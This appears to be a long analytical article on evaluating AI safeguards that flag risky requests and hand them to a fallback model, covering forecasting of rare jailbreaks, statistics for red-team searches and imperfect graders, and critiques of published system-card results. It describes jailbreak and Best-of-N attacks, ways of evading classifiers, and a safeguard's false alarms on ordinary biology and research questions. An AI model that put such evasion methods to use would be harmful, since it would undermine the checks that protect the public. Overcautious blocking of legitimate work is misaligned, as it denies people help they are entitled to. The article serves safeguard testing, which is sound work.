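Anthropic concluded that breaking these safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. It expects them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts and plans to update them quickly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. The evidence supports this expectation for preventing complete, long attacks, but not for preventing every harmful answer, since the institute got some within hours. These searches also didn't rule out the bypass that Amazon researchers found.

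### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from prompts that come close to causing them. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a particular kind of output. A prompt with a 1% probability of producing a harmful output will usually look safe in a test, but it is much closer to causing a failure than one with a probability of 0.001%.

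They convert this probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, then among the riskiest prompts

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a test and extend the line to rarer prompts. Each tenfold increase in rarity then multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

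Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest one in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has 1%. Here −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so the factor is two-thirds:

| Rarity of the prompt | −ln p | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% | Test |
| One in 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% | Test |
| One in 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% | Forecast |
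| One in 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% | Forecast |

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. But the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

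These tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating and grading many answers. In a smaller test that checked real answers for a key word, the average error corresponded to a factor of only about 1.5.

The method assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't test it against attackers who change their prompts in response to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) illustrate the problem in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion prompts in real use will contain about a hundred. If these prompts are unlike the rest, the scores of ordinary prompts may be a poor guide to them.

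Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. To correct this, they train the model itself so that its riskiest prompts follow the line more closely. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

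A tester could apply the same idea to a flag by measuring how close the classifier's scores for harmful prompts come to the threshold. But the test set would lack prompts that avoid the flag in a way an attacker has newly invented, so a reassuring forecast would be weak evidence that the flag would catch them.

Other methods estimate how often a particular prompt draws a harmful answer, so they can show how dangerous a known missed prompt is, but they don't find new ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes importance sampling, which generates answers with a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weights them by how likely the original model was to give them. The method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one.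 According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the estimate can fail badly if the unsafe version rarely gives the kinds of harmful answers that the original does.

### What "nothing found after N hours" supports

If experts searched for N hours without finding a missed prompt, and had the same chance of success in every hour, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their success rate at 3/N per hour. That limit is about one success per 333 hours after a 1,000-hour search, but about one per seven hours after a 20-hour search. A 20-hour search that finds nothing is therefore consistent with a safeguard that similar experts would usually break within a day.

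The chance of success usually varies from hour to hour, because an attack may take weeks to develop. If 100 people each search for ten hours, their results provide little evidence about attacks that take one person 50 hours to build. The limit also applies only to people with similar skills and tools. Even among them, if 1,000 attackers later spend ten hours each, a rate of one success per 333 hours would give about 30 successes, and one may be enough if the attacker shares it.

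If a search would probably have found a serious weakness in the flag and didn't, that is evidence that the weakness is absent. It doesn't prove that no missed prompts exist, since the next attacker could still succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance beforehand that the flag has a serious weakness. If the search would find such a weakness 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 17%. The chance falls only to 47% if the search would find it 10% of the time.

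The quality of the search therefore matters most, and testers can measure it by running the search on a safeguard with known weaknesses. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73% of tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with their default safeguards. Those results make its 5% on Fable 5 much more informative, because they show that the attacker was capable of succeeding.

Testers can also plant weaknesses, for example by secretly switching off the flag for ten narrow topics. If the experts find eight of the ten and no other weaknesses, there are probably few others that are equally easy to find. Real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones, so testers should report the result with the hours spent searching, the experts' tools and access, and the exact version of the classifier.

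## Correcting for graders that make mistakes

Testers find a missed prompt in a sample only if the grader recognizes it. People are too slow to grade hundreds of thousands of prompts, so testers often use a language model instead. A model that is accurate enough for flagged prompts can be useless for unflagged ones, even if its error rates are the same in both groups.

### The same grader in both groups

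Suppose a grader catches 90% of the harmful prompts in the invented service and wrongly calls 1% of the harmless ones harmful.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 2,000 | 500 |
| Harmful prompts that the grader catches | 1,800 | 450 |
| Harmless prompts that the grader calls harmful | 80 | 9,895 |
| True rate of harmful prompts | 20% | 0.05% |
| Rate that the grader reports | 18.8% | 1.04% |
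| Share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right | 96% | 4% |

The reported rate is close to the true rate for flagged prompts but about twenty times too high for unflagged ones. A tester who used these counts to calculate recall would get 1,880 / 12,225, or 15%, instead of 80%.

The bottom row follows from a formula in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*:

share of verdicts that are right = aθ / [aθ + (1 − b)(1 − θ)]

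Here θ is the true rate of harmful prompts, a is the share of harmful prompts that the grader catches, and b is the share of harmless prompts that it correctly labels harmless. When θ is tiny, false alarms outnumber correct flags unless b is almost exactly 1.

Comparing two arms avoids most of this bias. If the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in both arms, its false alarms cancel on average, and the measured difference is a + b − 1 = 0.89 times the true difference. But the false alarms still add noise. Detecting a halving of the rate of harmful answers to unflagged prompts would take about 12.5 million prompts per arm with this grader, compared with about 186,000 with a perfect one.

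False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. An attack called Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variants of a request and is counted as successful if the grader calls any of the answers harmful. Even if the grader mislabels just one harmless answer in 10,000, the attack would appear to succeed on 63% of the requests whose 10,000 answers were all harmless.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people check 6,642 answers that a model grader had labeled harmful, from four open models under five kinds of attack. By the paper's counts, only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful (its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). In one comparison of the attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correcting for false alarms and the lowest after.

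### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the tester knows a and b, algebra can remove the bias. Rogan and Gladen showed how to do this for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The reported rate r is the sum of the correct verdicts and the false alarms:

r = aθ + (1 − b)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (r + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

For the unflagged group, this is (0.01045 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or 0.0505%, which is the correct 500 prompts. But the numerator is the small difference between a reported rate of 1.045% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so a tiny error in b changes the result enormously:

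| Assumed accuracy on harmless prompts (b) | Estimated harmful prompts, flagged | Estimated harmful prompts, unflagged | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 1,991 | −613 | Impossible (144%) |
| 99.0% (correct) | 2,000 | 500 | 80% |
| 99.1% | 2,009 | 1,611 | 55% |

Assuming 99.1% instead of 99.0% triples the estimated number of missed prompts but barely affects the flagged group. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the correction often gives negative estimates and that its users treat a and b as known, although they are also estimated from data.

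Researchers often replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a model that judged whether items from different peer reviewers were similar. It was right about 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (96.8%), so a reported rate below 3.2% would give a negative corrected rate, which the researchers set to zero. Their confidence intervals do account for the uncertainty in both of the model's accuracy figures. A tester who reported only the zero for a safeguard would be claiming that the flag misses nothing.

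Measuring b precisely enough takes many human grades. If people grade 10,000 harmless prompts, the standard error of b is 0.1 percentage points, as large as the errors in the table. Estimating the number of missed prompts to within 250 would take about 750,000 grades. In the unflagged group, an error in b shifts the estimate 1,979 times as much as an equal error in a. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ratio for a related method.

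The correction works much better for common outcomes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a grader that recognizes 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 human grades. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates. At all but a few of those rates, the 95% interval based on raw grades almost never contained the true rate. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. In a test on real votes between pairs of chatbots, the corrected intervals were also reliable but 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is tolerable for a win rate near 50% but too wide for a rate of 0.05%.

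### Reading everything the grader marks

If people review every unflagged prompt that the grader marks as harmful, they don't need to know b. In the invented service, they would read 10,345 prompts and find 450 harmful ones. Stopping there would cause verification bias again, because they would miss the 50 harmful prompts among the 979,655 that the grader passed.

People therefore need to read a random sample of the passed prompts too, and weight the results as in any stratified test. If they read 10,000, the standard error of the estimated number of missed prompts is about 70, compared with 154 for a random sample of the same total size. There is a 60% chance that the 10,000 contain no harmful prompts. In that case, by the rule of three, there could be up to about 290 harmful prompts among all the passed ones, so the flag would have missed between 450 and 740 in total.

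If a grader marks nothing, there are no positives to review. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the automated checks on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The pass-or-fail verdict showed no failures in 100 conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't work here because, with a = 0 and b = 1, it divides zero by zero.

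But the model grader did note suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. The program ignored the grader's scores and reported a failure only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. A tester should therefore check how the grader's verdicts affect the published figure.

### Measuring errors in each group and arm

The grader may catch a smaller share of the harmful prompts in the unflagged group, because people have disguised some of them. If so, a tester who measures *a* on flagged prompts and uses it for both groups will underestimate the number of missed prompts. Measuring *a* separately for the unflagged group requires harmful prompts from that group, but a random sample of 10,000 contains only about five. The tester can add prompts from a directed search, although these may be easier or harder to recognize than those in ordinary traffic.

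The grader's error rates can also differ between the arms, especially when a fallback model writes the answers in one of them. Suppose the grader wrongly calls 1% of the main model's harmless answers harmful, but 3% of the fallback model's, because the fallback discusses the dangerous topic while refusing. If the tester uses 1% for both arms, the corrected rate of harmful answers among flagged prompts with the fallback on is 2.6% instead of 0.4%. The fallback then seems to reduce harmful answers by 74% instead of 96%.

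Fiedler (2026) found a much worse case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader and a single estimate of its errors for both models, the corrected result put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% range of 19 to 49 points behind. Estimating the grader's errors separately for each model gave a range that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

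The grader was the underlying problem. Its value of a + b − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. A value of 0 means that the grader's verdicts contain no information. Fiedler recommends reporting this value for each model, with its uncertainty, and weakening the claim if the value is low or differs between models.

### Hiding the flag and the arm from the grader

A grader who knows that the classifier flagged a prompt may be quicker to call it harmful, and one who knows that the safeguard was on may expect a harmless answer. Either bias can make the grades differ where the prompts or answers themselves don't.

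Before grading, the tester should remove the flag, the arm, the name of the model and any notice that the service switched models. Model graders need the same precautions, including the removal of any warning that the safeguard added to the conversation. People who check a model grader's work shouldn't know its verdicts, so the tester should shuffle the marked prompts with the sample of passed ones. The style of an answer may still reveal which model wrote it. The tester can check the blinding by asking graders to guess the arm and seeing whether they do better than chance.

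*SARSteer* (2025), which describes a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, checks its model grader against human judgments. People judged 500 answers without knowing which model had written them, whether the defense was on, or how the grader had labeled them. Of the 314 answers people judged safe, the grader had labeled 43 unsafe, and of the 186 they judged unsafe, it had labeled 3 safe. The paper concludes that the measured benefit of the defense is, if anything, too small.

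That conclusion is sound if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates with the defense on and off. But if the defense makes refusals shorter, so that they mention the dangerous topic less often, the grader may raise fewer false alarms with the defense on, which would overstate the benefit. Counting the grader's errors separately for each arm would show whether this happens.

### Combining many model grades with a few human ones

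Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct a model grader. The model grades everything, people grade a random sample, and the tester subtracts the model's average error on that sample:

estimate = model's rate on all prompts − (model's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

A refined version, PPI++, controls how much the model's grades count:

estimate = human rate on the sample + w × (model's rate on all prompts − model's rate on the sample)

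The tester chooses the weight w to minimize noise. Setting w = 1 gives the basic method, and setting w = 0 uses only the human grades. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the basic method is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that no standard method can beat PPI++ for yes-or-no grades.

The stratified form, as in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024), applies the correction separately in each group and then combines the results. Suppose the 90%-and-99% grader reads all the traffic of the invented service, and people grade 1,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged prompts. The standard errors of the estimated numbers of harmful prompts are:

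| Method | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades only | 120 | 221 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 54 | 1,100 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50 | 980 |
| PPI++ | 49 | 217 |

The model's grades cut the error by more than half in the flagged group. In the unflagged group, two of the methods give estimates that are four to five times less precise than an estimate that ignores the model. PPI++ avoids this by giving the model's grades a weight of only about 0.04, so the grades hardly help. Human effort is better spent on the prompts that the grader marks.

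Lee and colleagues give a general formula for when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than human grades alone. With a grader that is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless prompts, the correction is more precise only if the true rate is between about 1% and 99%. They also tested seven models as graders of the chatbot votes, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human grades alone.

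Prediction-powered inference also requires the human sample to come from the group the tester is measuring. The grader underestimates the rate in the flagged group by 1.2 percentage points. A tester who added those 1.2 points to the unflagged group's reported rate would estimate about 22,000 missed prompts. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't have this problem if a and b are the same in both groups.

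Shen and colleagues tried to get more accurate estimates from a small number of human grades by restricting a and b to plausible ranges. In one experiment, they estimated how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, using a version of Llama 3.3 as the grader. Their method reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. A stratified version, which grouped answers by the grader's confidence, reduced it by up to about 30%, which is roughly the reduction expected from collecting 40% more human grades.

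### Graders that share the flag's blind spots

If a company trains its grader on the same examples as its flag, the grader may miss the same harmful prompts as the flag. Suppose the grader catches 95% of the harmful prompts that the flag caught but only 10% of those that the flag missed, and people remove all the grader's false alarms. The tester counts 1,900 harmful prompts in the flagged group and 50 in the unflagged group, so the flag's recall seems to be 97% instead of 80%. Dividing both counts by 0.95 to correct for the grader's misses still gives 97%. Grading more traffic doesn't help, because the grader makes the same error in every batch. A test set selected by the flag also overstates recall, because it leaves out harmful prompts that the flag missed.

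Giving a grader the same rules as the flag can have the same effect. If those rules don't mention a kind of harm, the grader has no reason to report it. Even if it detects the harm, it may have nowhere to record it. The model that Zhang and colleagues studied could score only intent, brand voice and personalization. It wrote 114 notes about mishandled order confirmations or shopping carts, and it scored 113 of those conversations as brand-voice problems.

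Using a grader from another company is safer but doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four other model graders with the human verdicts. On answers that all the others had judged wrongly, one grader was right only 17% of the time, far below its overall accuracy. For some kinds of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The test was unusually hard because it included only answers that another grader had already called harmful, so it doesn't measure how accurate these graders are on ordinary answers.

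Two checks can expose a blind spot that the flag and the grader share. The tester can give the grader harmful prompts that experts found by searching for the flag's misses, and compare its catch rate on these with its catch rate on flagged harmful prompts. People can also read a random sample of the prompts that both the flag and the grader passed, using a definition of harm that doesn't come from the flag's rules. In the example, those prompts include 450 harmful ones, and a sample of 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of missing them all.

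## What published evaluations of flag-triggered safeguards show

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, so any difference in their results must come from Fable 5's classifiers, the fallback to Opus 4.8, added instructions or chance. Anthropic can run both models and published several comparisons in the June 2026 system card, but for cybersecurity it published an inference instead of a comparison.

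### Cybersecurity scores that Anthropic inferred

The card gives Mythos 5's scores on several cybersecurity benchmarks but none for Fable 5. Anthropic reasons that Fable 5 must perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently in all of these tests and Opus 4.8 takes over after a flag. It concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

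That claim is about the safeguard's effect on flagged inputs, but the evidence for it is about recall. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 episodes. The other three were 0.7% of the total, and if the episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the unflagged share would be about 0.15% to 2.1%.

The episodes aren't independent, because they consist of ten attempts at each of only 41 software flaws. If the three unflagged episodes all involved the same flaw, the classifiers were unreliable for one flaw in 41, and the range for the share of such flaws is 0.06% to 13%. An attacker targeting that flaw would evade the classifiers in about three of every ten attempts.

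Still, a few unflagged episodes would hardly change Fable 5's average score. ExploitBench divides progress toward a working exploit into 16 steps. Mythos 5 completed 10.75 of them on average when the test program urged it to continue after it stopped early, and Opus 4.8 completed 5.56. Even with 2.1% of episodes unflagged, Fable 5 would average only 5.67 steps if it matched Mythos 5 in those episodes and Opus 4.8 in the rest.

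### The work done before the flag

The flag came after an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300. In real use, Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, would do the work up to that point, and Opus 4.8 would then continue with that work in the conversation history. If the early work added only one step per episode, the average would rise from 5.56 to 6.56. Work before the flag could therefore matter much more than missed episodes.

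The average also doesn't show how often the flag came late. If half the flags came at turn 4 and half at turn 50, the average would still be 27. A more useful figure would be the number of steps the model had completed when the flag came.

A head start could be especially valuable on another benchmark, which asks models to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 often takes control of a processor register but rarely turns this into a full exploit. The fallback will therefore help only if the flag comes before Fable 5 has worked out how to complete the exploit.

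Anthropic ran these tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, so the model never changed in the middle of an episode. Anthropic could test the inference by having Opus 4.8 continue each recorded episode from the point of the flag, then comparing the results with those of Opus 4.8 working from the start. Running Fable 5 with its fallback on would be simpler.

The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 repeats the inference and again gives no cyber scores for the public model. The fallback is still Opus 4.8, but the unrestricted model has improved, with Mythos 5.1 exploiting Firefox in 98.0% of trials. Red-teamers also obtained exploits in four sessions by combining Fable 5.1's answers to permitted requests with work by a weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well by themselves, but confirming this would require comparing their results with and without Fable 5.1's answers.

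### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on ordinary tasks

In four of the benchmarks in its main results table, Anthropic did run both models, with Fable 5's fallback on:

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder programming) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
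| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

Each model made 2,500 attempts on SWE-bench Verified. If we treat these as independent, the 90% interval for the change in score runs from −1.5 to +0.5 percentage points, so a large loss on this kind of task is unlikely. This is good evidence about the average programming task but weaker evidence about unflagged tasks, because the score also includes any tasks that triggered a fallback. The stronger argument against a large loss on unflagged tasks is that the same weights handle them in both models.

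Terminal-Bench is more informative because Anthropic also reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, or about 93 of 445, fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. If the safeguards changed nothing in the other trials, the whole 3.7-point drop came from these 93, and the formula for the average effect gives

Δ_F = −3.7 / 0.209 ≈ −18 percentage points

This difference is surprisingly large, because Opus 4.8 scored only 5.3 points below Mythos 5 on the whole benchmark. If the fallback had lowered scores by 5.3 points in the flagged trials, Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9%.

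Opus 4.8 may be weakest on the flagged tasks, or switching models mid-task may itself hurt performance. Chance could also explain the gap. If all trials are treated as independent, the 95% range for the overall drop extends about 4.5 points either way, so the estimate for flagged trials could be anything from a 39-point loss to a small gain. Comparing all three models on the flagged tasks alone would help distinguish these explanations.

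### Harmful requests and the standing instructions

Anthropic also tested both models on harmful and benign requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran Fable 5 without a system prompt and again with the one planned for the Claude apps:

| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, no system prompt | Fable 5 with the apps' system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to harmful requests | 97.09% | 96.94% | 98.51% |
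| Refusals of benign requests | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Appropriate conversations about suicide and self-harm | 54% (± 14) | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |

The classifiers and fallback had no detectable effect on these tests, as a comparison of the first two columns shows. They may still be useful, because the new classifiers cover only a few subjects and most of the test requests would never trigger them. When a request does trigger one, Opus 4.8 answers, and its rate of harmless answers is 97.46%. The two models behave so similarly that switching between them can't change this score much.

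The fallback is supposed to limit how useful a harmful answer can be, because Opus 4.8 knows less than Fable 5. To test this, graders would have to judge how much each answer helps with the harm, not only whether it helps.

The refusal rates also don't count some false alarms. If a benign biology question triggers a fallback and Opus 4.8 answers it, the test records an answer rather than a refusal. Fable 5 could therefore have many false alarms despite its refusal rate of 0.01%.

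The system prompt, which applies to every input, had a much clearer effect. It roughly halved harmful answers, from 3.06% to 1.49%, but raised refusals of benign requests by 0.48 percentage points. The improvement in conversations about suicide and self-harm is too large to be due to chance, even with the wide error margins.

The September card reports 99.54% harmless answers for Fable 5 in the apps, up from 98.51% in June. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of its evaluations. But the figure without a system prompt stayed at 96.94%, which suggests that the system prompt or the app's configuration changed rather than the test requests. Comparing Fable 5's June result with Fable 5.1's 99.53% would show an improvement of about one point, but the two models' September results differ by only 0.01 points.

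### Simulated misuse with the safeguards on

For its main behavioral audit, Anthropic has one model play users and invent situations to provoke bad behavior from another. The audit normally tests the model without its classifiers. In June, Anthropic ran a smaller version with the classifiers and fallback on, using only misuse scenarios. It ran about 440 investigations each on Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, and found Fable 5 the least susceptible to misuse overall. Over half of Fable 5's conversations fell back to Opus.

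This supports a claim about how Fable 5 as a whole compares with Anthropic's other products. It doesn't measure the effect of Fable 5's safeguards, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 differ in their weights as well as their classifiers. Mythos 5 would have been the right comparison, but Anthropic audited it with about 2,900 investigations, a wider range of scenarios and a second investigator model, so its scores aren't comparable with Fable 5's.

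In September, Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with about 720 investigations of each. Fable 5.1 had all of its classifiers, and a flag could trigger a fallback to another model. Mythos 5.1 had all but the cyber classifiers, and a flag could block it but not trigger a fallback. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on forbidden cyberattack requests, while the fallback made Fable 5.1 slightly worse on several other measures.

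Anthropic attributes the worse safety score with the safeguard to the fallback models, which it says are somewhat less well behaved than Fable 5.1 but also less capable of helping with serious harm. It adds that scores this low mostly reflect whether a model is willing to give slight help. This explanation is plausible, but the two arms differed in both their classifiers and their response to a flag. A third arm that used all the classifiers but responded to flags with blocks instead of fallbacks would show the effect of the fallback.

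### How outside testers scored fallbacks

Outside testers couldn't use Mythos 5, so they had no "off" arm, and they had to decide what to do when Opus 4.8 answered a question meant for Fable 5. This happened far more often in some tests than in others:

| Inputs | Counted by | Share with a flag or fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Real use, according to Anthropic at launch | Session | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | Task | About 8% |
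| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Trial | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Task | About 35% |
| Anthropic's misuse investigations | Conversation | Over half |
| ExploitBench | Episode | 99.3% |

The figure for real use comes from IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, an Italian news report. It covers sessions, most of which never involve a restricted subject, so the much higher rates on benchmarks don't contradict it.

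Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, counted answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, as Fable 5's own. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this gave Fable 5 first place on the company's index, with a score of 64.9. The score is a fair measure of what people get from the product with the fallback enabled, but not of Fable 5's own ability, because Opus 4.8 contributed to about one task in twelve.

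Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores with fallbacks and one that counted every refusal as a failure:

| | With fallbacks | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

On GPQA Diamond, counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The benchmark has 198 questions, so Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered about 75 that Fable 5's safeguards had refused. If Opus 4.8 was right as often on the refused questions as the combined system was overall, the classifiers flagged about 40% of the benchmark.

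Despite so many fallbacks, the combined system did almost as well as Mythos 5, which scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test. GPQA Diamond is now so easy for leading models that replacing one with another barely affects the score. A high score with fallbacks is therefore weak evidence that users lose nothing on harder scientific work.

The overall index fell by only 0.22 points, while the GPQA Diamond score fell by 37.62. GPQA Diamond is almost certainly not in the index. If it were, its fall would have lowered the index by 37.62 points times its weight, so that weight could be no more than 0.22 / 37.62, or about 0.6%. The small change in the index shows only that its own tasks rarely lead to refusals that a fallback would have rescued.

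The 93.18% score applies to users of the Claude apps, and the 55.56% score to developers who haven't turned on the fallback. Both ways of scoring are valid, and the choice should depend on which group the score is for.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, separated tasks that Fable 5 finished alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took part as a fallback. Claude Code, the program used, recorded switches between the models in a separate log rather than in the answer, so separating the tasks took some work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate on tasks with a fallback was 17.6%.

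The lower rate is more likely due to the switch to a weaker model than to the flagged tasks being harder, since GPT-5.5 apparently did no worse on all tasks (24.0%) than on those that Fable 5 finished alone. However, the published figures are slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks had a fallback, Fable 5's overall pass rate should be 21.0%, not the reported 22.0%.

The group of tasks that Fable 5 finished alone is also biased, because a longer task has more chances to trigger a flag. If Fable 5 gives up early on some tasks, those tasks are more likely to stay in the group and lower the group's pass rate. Comparing models on the same tasks doesn't remove this bias, because only Fable 5's behavior determined which tasks were included.

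The ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its usual evaluation on Fable 5 because it refused to let Anthropic store its private test questions. Anthropic requires all Fable 5 users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. A safeguard's rules on keeping data can therefore affect who is able to test it.

### A flag that outsiders couldn't see

These testers could tell when a fallback had occurred, but Anthropic's original safeguard on requests about building frontier language models gave no sign when it was triggered. It affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. If AI researchers sent 0.3% of all requests, that could be one in ten of theirs. Understanding AI reports that critics worried the safeguard would prevent academic researchers from benchmarking the model.

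The worry was justified, because a tester who can't see the flag can't test only flagged prompts or sample them more often, and can only compare averages over all inputs. Suppose that 10% of Fable 5's answers are poor even without the hidden safeguard, and that the safeguard made every flagged answer poor. The overall rate would rise from 10% to 10.027%. Detecting that increase would take about 19 million prompts per arm, and outsiders had no version without the safeguard to compare against.

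Writing a set of questions about training language models wouldn't have helped much either, because a low score could have come from the safeguard or from the model's weakness in the subject.

According to Anthropic's system card, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model. Anthropic then compared the model with and without the released version and found no increase in signs of distress. This is a proper on-and-off comparison, but it doesn't show how much worse the answers became.

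Anthropic confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it had switched to a visible fallback, so outsiders can now count these flags and either leave out the affected answers or score them separately. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting this subject altogether. One drawback of visible flags is that people trying to get around the safeguard can see when to reword a request.

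### Fewer biology fallbacks

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier for Fable 5 that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Users had complained about the original classifier. For example, IlSoftware.it reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology.

The 85% drop, like the fall in blocks with Fable 5.2, is a change in the flag rate and doesn't show what share of harmful inputs the safeguard catches. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate, so "generally" could mean 99% of the time or 90%.

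Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks and the new one causes 150 on the same requests, an 85% drop. If more than 150 of the original 1,000 requests were harmful or dual-use, the new classifier must be missing some of them. In the invented service, where 2,000 of 10,000 flagged prompts are harmful, an 85% cut would leave 1,500 flags, and recall would fall from 80% to 60% at best. Fable 5's old classifier stopped ordinary questions about health and schoolwork, so its share of false alarms was probably much higher, and a large drop with little or no loss of recall is plausible.

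Anthropic is unusually well placed to check what its new biology classifier misses. The old classifier flagged almost everything about biology, so nearly all the harmful biology requests that the new one misses should be among those that only the old one flagged. A tester could run both classifiers on the same traffic and grade a random sample of that group. If a sample of 3,000 contained no harmful requests, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the share of harmful requests in the group, with 95% confidence. The test would not find requests that both classifiers miss, such as one disguised so well that it doesn't look like biology.

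The fallback model for flagged biology questions had also changed, from Opus 4.8 at launch to Opus 5 by August. Anyone comparing harmful answers before and after the update would need to use the same fallback model in both arms to separate the effects of the two changes.

### What Anthropic measured for Fable 5.1

The September card has more direct evidence about the cyber flag. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's classifiers on examples from every category of cyber harm they are meant to block, and reports that they "fully saturate" the test, which presumably means they flagged all or nearly all of the examples. Unlike the counts of fallbacks, this result measures recall. But a perfect score on 300 examples would be consistent with missing up to 1% of similar requests, and a saturated test can't show whether the next version of a classifier is better.

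Another test measured how the classifiers handle requests to find software vulnerabilities. The classifiers are supposed to block this work on compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need, and allow it on source code, which defenders usually have. Anthropic took the test requests from traffic that its monitoring probes had selected, and a language model graded them. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the defensive work than Fable 5 did.

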